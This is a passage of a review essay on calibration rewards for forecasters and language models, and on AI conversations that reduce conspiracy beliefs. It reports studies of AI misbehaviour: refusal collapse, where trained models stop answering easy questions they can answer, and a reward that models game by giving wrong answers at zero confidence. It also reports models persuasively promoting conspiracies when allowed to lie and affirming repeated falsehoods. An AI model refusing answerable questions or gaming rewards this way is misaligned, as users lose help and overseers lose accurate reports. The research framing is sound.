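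Weather forecasters also have excellent data, so their records do not prove that feedback made them well calibrated. Good calibration about rain is also not evidence of good calibration about elections.

### What training does for forecasters

Mellers and her colleagues ran their experiments in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Over two years, volunteers estimated the probability of 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a 45-minute course on probability, which taught them to check how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

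The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

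| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, working alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, working alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, "superforecasters" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered these scores by 6% to 10%. The superforecasters did far better, but they were the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, worked in teams and revised their forecasts much more often.

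Training improved both calibration and resolution, which is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. The improvement in resolution suggests that the course did more than make people cautious.

All the forecasters could see their Brier scores, whether or not they had taken the course, so the experiment measured the effect of adding instruction to feedback, not the effect of feedback alone.

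The benefit of the course is also disputed. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, so they could pick easy ones or wait until the outcome was nearly clear. Hauenstein and colleagues separated these choices from forecasting ability in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024). In their analysis, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, vanished or reversed.

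The original study compared scores within each question, and the effect of training remained after controlling for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Trained people may still have been better at choosing questions they knew something about. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing is part of the skill, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period. For a comparison with language models, the narrower ability to forecast accurately on questions one did not choose matters more, because a model has to deal with whatever the user asks.

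The questions covered wars, elections and economies, so the course helped students forecast a wide range of events they had not practised on. But all the questions were about forecasting world affairs, and the experiment did not test whether the benefit carried over to other subjects.

### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can apply the same kind of score to a language model. The model gives an answer *y* and a probability *p* that the answer is right. An automatic grader sets valid(y) to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is:

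valid(y) − (p − valid(y))²

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts a Brier penalty for misplaced confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one earns −p². Suppose a model is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
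| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states certainty. In general, a model that states confidence *p* and is right with probability *q* earns 2*pq* − *p*² on average. This is highest when *p* = *q*, where it equals *q*², so the model can also earn more by becoming more accurate. At 80% accuracy, stating 0.8 earns 0.64.

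Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed this reward in 2025. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the rule that a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 2t − 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when that chance is above *t*. The paper then assumes the model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below *t*, and averages the points over every threshold from 0 to 1.

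For a wrong answer, the thresholds below *p* contribute −p to the average and the thresholds above *p*, at which the model abstains, contribute p − p², for a total of −p². For a right answer, the thresholds below *p* contribute p instead, so the total is 2p − p², which equals 1 − (1 − p)². A single round of training therefore covers every threshold, and the user can choose one afterwards.

### From mathematics to trivia

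Wu and her colleagues used this reward to train the small model Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They also tried reading confidence from the "critic", a second network that some forms of reinforcement learning use to predict the reward.

The table shows results on 100 very hard mathematics problems and on SimpleQA, the set of questions about obscure facts. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than guessing). Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

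| Model | Maths: right | Maths: AUROC | Maths: calibration error | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Trained with right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Trained with confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Confidence read from critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
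| GPT-5, prompted to state confidence | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The training clearly worked on mathematics. The small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5, but its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones than GPT-5's did. It was also no less accurate than it would have been with ordinary training.

The transfer to SimpleQA was weaker. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge, and the rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 gives this some support. But the trained model was still badly overconfident. If it had abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would have answered correctly or avoided a wrong answer on 54% of the questions. A model that always abstained would have avoided a wrong answer on 94%. The trained model must therefore have given wrong answers with at least 50% confidence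 on at least 40% of the questions, compared with about 80% before training.

### Fixed penalties and confidence targets

A simpler method is to let the model abstain during training and subtract a fixed number of points for each wrong answer. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the model maximizes its expected score by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A hospital that wanted a 90% threshold would need a penalty of 9 points and therefore a separately trained model.

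Fixed penalties also treat a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts more for wrong answers whose words the model gave a high probability. It also adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the model's other attempts at the same question. If three other attempts were all right, the model loses 0.44 points for abstaining, and if all three were wrong, it gains 0.44. The method reduced calibration error by an average of 31% across two models and three sets of questions.

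Another approach is to state the required confidence in the prompt and train one model to follow it. Wu and her colleagues tried this first, varying the penalties with the stated threshold, but the model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in a common training method. For each question, the training program samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half abstain, and abstentions score 0. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so wrong answers end up at −1 and abstentions at +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which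 gives the same results. The division removes the difference between the penalties except in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and his colleagues left out the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the points for high targets. By the end, a model with a target of 90% gained 0.1 for a right answer and lost 0.9 for a wrong one, instead of gaining 1 and losing 9. The ratio of penalty to reward was still 9 to 1, so the threshold stayed at 90%.

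With the new method, raising the target from 10% to 90% made a 4-billion-parameter model abstain on 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. Models trained with a fixed penalty or with the earlier threshold method barely changed. The new method also reduced the model's ability only slightly. With a target of 0, the model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to answer correctly.

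An accuracy of 81% is still below a 90% target, and the shortfall was much larger on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, even the larger of the two models had a negative average score across all the targets, so it would have done better never answering. The training data included general knowledge questions as well as mathematics, so a lack of practice with factual questions cannot fully explain this result.

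### Training that ends in silence

Penalties can also teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering every question would lose points on average. The model had to choose at the start of each response whether to answer or refuse.

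Within ten training steps, the typical probability of answering an easy question fell from almost 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without rewards or penalties for the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the penalties for hard questions had caused it to stop.

This can happen because the same parameters influence the decision to answer every question. Penalties on hard questions lower the model's general tendency to answer, and the lower it gets, the harder it is to raise again. If the model answers with probability *P*, the training signal for this decision is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). That is 0.25 when *P* is 50%, but only about 0.001 when *P* is 0.1%. Developers usually add a second term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this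 pull shrinks by the same factor.

The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward rises as the model stops answering. A model that never answers scores 0, which is better than the negative score it started with.

A larger model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps and then began to answer again, although the researchers ran this test only once. They note that TruthRL and a similar method reduced false answers without such a collapse, and suggest that the training questions in those cases may have been easier for the models, so that answering everything did not lose points.

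Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, then hiding answers whose confidence falls below a threshold when the model is in use. Every training question then produces an answer to grade, so confidence that has fallen can always rise again. In their test, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the test does not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

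### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

If the reward is only the Brier penalty, −(p − valid(y))², a model can get the highest possible score by always giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained a small model with only this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

Adding a reward for accuracy closes the loophole only if that reward is large enough. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a model that honestly reports its chance q of being right earns q(2q − 1) on average. This is negative when q is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on the question, which earns 0. The table shows results for questions about a set of passages, some of which the researchers had removed.

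| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Accuracy and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The same reward barely lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another. A developer who tested it only on the first set would have missed the problem.

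The second row shows the reward that Wu and her colleagues used. It doesn't encourage wrong answers, but it gives models little incentive to improve on very hard questions. Because the average reward is q², raising accuracy from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Che and her colleagues therefore recommend giving accuracy more weight than the Brier penalty.

### Better discrimination or more caution?

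A model that lowered all its confidence ratings by the same amount could become better calibrated, but its AUROC would not change. The rise in AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90 on mathematics therefore shows that training improved sensitivity, at least as measured by the model's stated confidence. Ordinary training alone raised AUROC to 0.79.

Much of this improvement probably comes from making better use of information the model already contained. The critic predicted success almost as well (0.88) even though the model had not been trained to state its confidence. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that a classifier using a model's internal activity could decide when to answer much better than the model did. Human forecasters can also improve by looking for evidence, as can a model that searches the web, but a model that answers from memory cannot.

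Confidence targets mainly change a model's criterion for answering. He and his colleagues compared their method with Damani's confidence reward at equal rates of abstention and found similar error rates overall. Their model could follow stricter targets, but it was not clearly better than Damani's at telling which answers were wrong. It still had useful sensitivity, since moderately higher targets on competition mathematics removed many wrong answers and few right ones.

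The collapse was an extreme change in criterion. The model could still answer the easy questions, but its criterion had become so strict that it rarely did.

### Would calibrated models see fewer false patterns?

These training studies all tested models on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. None used random data, null contingencies or conspiracy stories, so whether the benefits extend to false patterns is open to debate.

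Calibrated confidence about single facts should help when the facts are invented. If a model writes a story with ten claims, each of which has an independent 80% chance of being true, the whole story has only an 11% chance. Wu and her colleagues trained models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, using only whether the final answer was right. The AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to as much as 0.79. A model that marked a doubtful step in this way could warn readers before it built further claims on it. (Errors in one answer tend to occur together, so multiplying the probabilities can exaggerate the doubt.)

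It should help much less when the facts are true but the connection between them is false. In the factory example, a model could be rightly 99% sure of each of the three events and still greatly overestimate the probability of a plot. Carro and colleagues gave the models they tested accurate lists of patients, and the models still overrated useless medicines.

Developers could apply the reward to the connection itself by generating patient lists in which the medicine works and others in which it does not, asking the model for the probability that it works, and scoring the answer. But calibration depends on how common real effects are. If the medicine worked in 80% of the training lists, a model that learned this rate would report too many effects in a field where only 10% of medicines work. If it worked in half of them, a model that always answered "50%" would be perfectly calibrated even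 if it could not tell which medicines work.

Conspiracy theories are harder to use for training because the reward depends on knowing the right answer. A forecaster eventually learns whether Berlusconi resigned, but many alleged plots are never settled in a way everyone accepts. Developers could use settled cases such as Watergate, but their outcomes are already in the models' training data. Invented cases avoid this problem because the developer can decide in advance which ones contain a plot and generate evidence to match. An experiment could train a model on patient lists and then test it on invented plots and coincidences, counting both the plots it misses and the coincidences it mistakes for plots.

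## Do evidence and prior warning correct models as they correct people?

Calibration training changes how a model weighs evidence in general, but a false belief can be addressed more directly by supplying the facts against it, or by warning people in advance about the tricks that make such beliefs convincing. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced conspiracy beliefs. Many psychologists had doubted that facts would work on conspiracy believers, who can treat contrary evidence as part of the cover-up.

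### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections were too general. People believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may never address the evidence that convinced a particular believer.

American participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then received each person's reasons and argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

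The table also includes two later experiments on conspiracy theories about recent news.

| Experiment | Compared with | Extra fall in belief (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | Unrelated conversation | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| 2024, second | Unrelated conversation | 12.3 | 0.79 |
| Attempt on Donald Trump's life | Unrelated conversation | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| | List of facts | 5.6 | 0.32 |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk | Unrelated conversation | 7.5 | 0.37 |
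| | List of facts | 6.5 | 0.35 |

The effect size (d = 1.15) is so large partly because everyone started with a rating above 50. This narrowed the spread of ratings, and d is measured in units of that spread. Of the people who discussed their theory, 27% ended up rating it below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The other 73% still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

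The change lasted, with no significant difference between belief right after the conversation and belief ten days or two months later. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who rated the theory as extremely important to them.

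These are the original figures, and the journal *Science* has since published a warning about them. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The errors therefore seem unlikely to have created the effect.

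### Why the conversations worked

In *Just the facts*, the same three researchers varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not the model announced that it wanted to change the person's mind, including when it offered information without trying to persuade. They failed only when the model had to persuade people without presenting counter-evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which reports an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

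People can also find false evidence persuasive. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) told models to argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants found those that argued for the theory more informative. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A later correction also reversed the effect.

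The conversations show that many believers respond to what looks like good evidence, but not that they can tell good evidence from bad. In the 2024 study, the evidence was good because the model supplied accurate facts. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

### Conspiracy theories about last week's news

It is less obvious how facts could help just after an event, when few are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments included 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of the events. Half talked to a Google Gemini model whose instructions contained the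 known facts, a quarter read a list of 15 facts, and a quarter debated cats and dogs with the model.

The conversations reduced belief about half as much as in 2024. They still reduced it more than the list did, which suggests that people benefit from having the facts applied to their own suspicions. But the conversations were also explicit attempts to persuade, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of tailoring.

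Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about the shooting, the model used facts and reasoning less than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions or recommended reliable sources. This need not contradict *Just the facts*, because the model still had some facts to offer and could point out that nobody had produced evidence of a plot. The conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation of the shooting, perhaps because little official explanation existed.

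In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with three in the cats-and-dogs group and none in the group that read the list. The researchers counted these people as unchanged, which is a reasonable precaution, but some may have left more convinced.

The evidence that the benefit spreads to other theories is weaker. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught another gunman on his property. People who had talked to the model about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second. The conversations in the Kirk experiment, however, had no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month later, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers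 adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

### Warning people in advance

Some conspiracies are real, so lowering belief in conspiracy theories is not always an improvement. A few participants in the 2024 study named a real one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The conversation did not significantly change their belief, but with so few of them, the true average effect could have been anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

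Researchers also disagree about whether prebunking, which means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it, makes people better at spotting false news or merely more suspicious of all news. Some prebunking uses short videos, and some uses games such as *Bad News*, in which players spread fake news themselves to learn how it works. Either effect could lead players to call more false headlines false.

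In the table below, the criterion is how suspicious a headline must seem before the reader calls it false, and d′ is again sensitivity.

| Reader | Criterion | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 24 points | 1 |
| Afterwards, more suspicious | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 1 |
| Afterwards, more discerning | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 62 points | 2 |

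With either change, the reader catches 69% of false headlines. If 50 headlines in 1,000 are false, each reader catches about 35 of them, but the suspicious reader also rejects 293 true ones, while the discerning reader rejects about 63.

Many experiments measure discernment as the difference between people's average ratings of true and false items. The psychologist Higham warns that this measure also depends on where people set their criteria. In the table, the difference grows from 24 to 38 points even though the suspicious reader is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Higham recommends AUROC, which accounts for every possible criterion. AUROC would be 0.76 for the first two readers and 0.92 for the third.

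An early reanalysis of this kind found that two of the games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, had not made players better at telling comparable true and false headlines apart, only more likely to answer "false". Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. They also report, in a passage Stafford quotes in *Helping people spot misinformation*, that the warnings did not make people more biased towards answering "false".

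The larger analysis is stronger evidence, and it uses the kind of measure the critics asked for. Its co-author Sander van der Linden helped develop some of the games, so an independent team should repeat it. It also concerns misleading news in general, and someone who can recognise a manipulative headline may still see a plot in three coincidences at a factory.

### Giving a model the evidence

For models, the closest counterpart to a factual conversation is retrieval. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. This can fail if the search misses the right passage or if the model contradicts the passage it was given.

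The Kirk experiment is an example of the second failure. The model was supposed to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Its training data ended before Kirk's assassination, but its instructions described the shooting and allowed it to check facts on the web. It still told participants in 34 conversations, about one in thirty, that he had not been killed. Its training probably outweighed the text it was given, but nobody examined its internal activity to find out.

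Models can also accept false evidence too easily. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. A model that relies on retrieved documents will likewise repeat their mistakes.

Even successful retrieval does not change a model's parameters, so the next user who asks the same question benefits only if the program finds the passage again. By contrast, participants in the 2024 study still believed their conspiracy theories less two months later.

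Developers can also split an answer into separate claims and check each one against a source, as the fact-checker did with the 128 claims. Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle automates this with a database. If no source is available, a program can ask the model the same question several times and flag claims that appear in only some of the answers. This catches guesses that change between answers but misses errors the model makes every time.

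Training a model to correct false premises is more like prebunking, because it happens before anyone asks the model a misleading question. Developers write questions that assume something untrue, such as why cats have feathers, and reward the model for correcting the assumption. The dispute about prebunking applies here too, because a model trained only on false premises could learn to object to every question. The training and the tests should therefore also include surprising premises that are true.

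Psychologists also call prebunking "inoculation", but "inoculation prompting" for models works differently. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on useful medical answers, some of which contain invented references. This would normally teach the model to invent references too. The developer therefore adds an instruction to each training question, such as "Make up references if you need to", and removes it when the model goes into use. The model can then learn to invent references *when told to*, which does less to strengthen a general habit of inventing them.

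A person who has played the game *Bad News* should be better at recognising manipulation by someone else, but inoculation prompting doesn't teach a model to recognise false claims. A user who gives the model the instruction used in training may well get invented references.

### Errors that rewording can fix

It makes sense to check whether a model already has the answer before giving it more evidence. Kim and colleagues did this by rewording each question in up to 30 ways, without adding hints. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and obscure facts, without access to documents.

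Kim and colleagues call an error a "semantic illusion" if at least one version corrects it, and a "confabulation" if the response stays wrong and confident in every version. If no version is right but at least one expresses doubt, they count the response as uncertain. The term "semantic illusion" comes from an experiment that asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Recoverable" is a clearer name for the semantic illusions, and "persistent" for the confabulations.

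They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving each only the original question. The last four rows of the table are averages for the seven methods that use an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, answers only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
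| Missed, answers only | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, "I don't know" invited | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected once detected, answers only | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected once detected, "I don't know" invited | 2% | 30% | 0% |

Persistent errors were clearly harder to correct than recoverable ones, but it is less certain that they are harder to detect. Across all 14 methods, detection was slightly worse for persistent errors even when the models had to answer. But the seven methods in the table missed both kinds about equally often until the researchers invited the models to say "I don't know". The methods then missed half of the persistent errors, although few such errors remained and the results varied widely between methods. Methods based on the model's internal activity detected persistent errors better than methods based on doubt expressed in its words, which is unsurprising because these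 answers express no doubt.

Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of persistent errors, while other methods corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacked the fact the model needed. They also audited 91 papers and found that 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, most of them without any test of rewording the question.

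The "recoverable" label can overstate what a model knows. For a typical recoverable error, Gemma gave the right answer to only 17% of the rewordings and Llama to 13%. A model that guesses with a 5% chance of being right each time has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts. Some errors may therefore have been labelled recoverable because of a lucky guess, not because the model knew the fact and had failed to use it. The "uncertain" label can similarly overstate a model's doubt, because a single expression of doubt is enough.

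The finding that persistent errors are hard to fix is also partly circular, since Kim and colleagues identified those errors as the ones that no rewording fixed. They reply, reasonably, that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything, but questions that models get wrong under every rewording are probably harder in other ways too. The 20% figure also comes from only three methods and two fairly small models, so it is weak evidence of how well a leading assistant of 2026 corrects itself by searching the web.

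### Lacking a fact, failing to use it and rejecting it

The rewording test distinguishes a model that lacks a fact from one that has the fact but fails to use it, two problems that look the same in a single answer. The first model needs a document or more training, while the second may only need a different question. People can also lack a fact or, as the question about Moses shows, overlook one they know.

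People can also understand a fact and still reject it, which psychologists often assumed was the main obstacle with conspiracy believers. But in the 2024 study, eight minutes of relevant facts weakened their belief for months, which suggests that many had never heard a good answer to their own reasons. Most still leaned towards their theory afterwards, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Those who trusted institutions and AI less also changed their minds less, as one would expect if some of them doubted the source.

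How a fact-check is tailored to a person may make little difference. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had a model fact-check the beliefs of 1,802 Republicans who thought that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. Some conversations tailored the argument to the person's information and others to their values. Both approaches lowered belief in the fraud, with no significant difference between them.

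The model that denied Kirk's death had also received the facts and contradicted them, but nothing suggests that it distrusted their source or was protecting a belief it cared about. An instruction to rely on the supplied text might have corrected it, whereas a conspiracy believer who thinks the authorities wrote the text to hide a plot would first need a reason to trust it.
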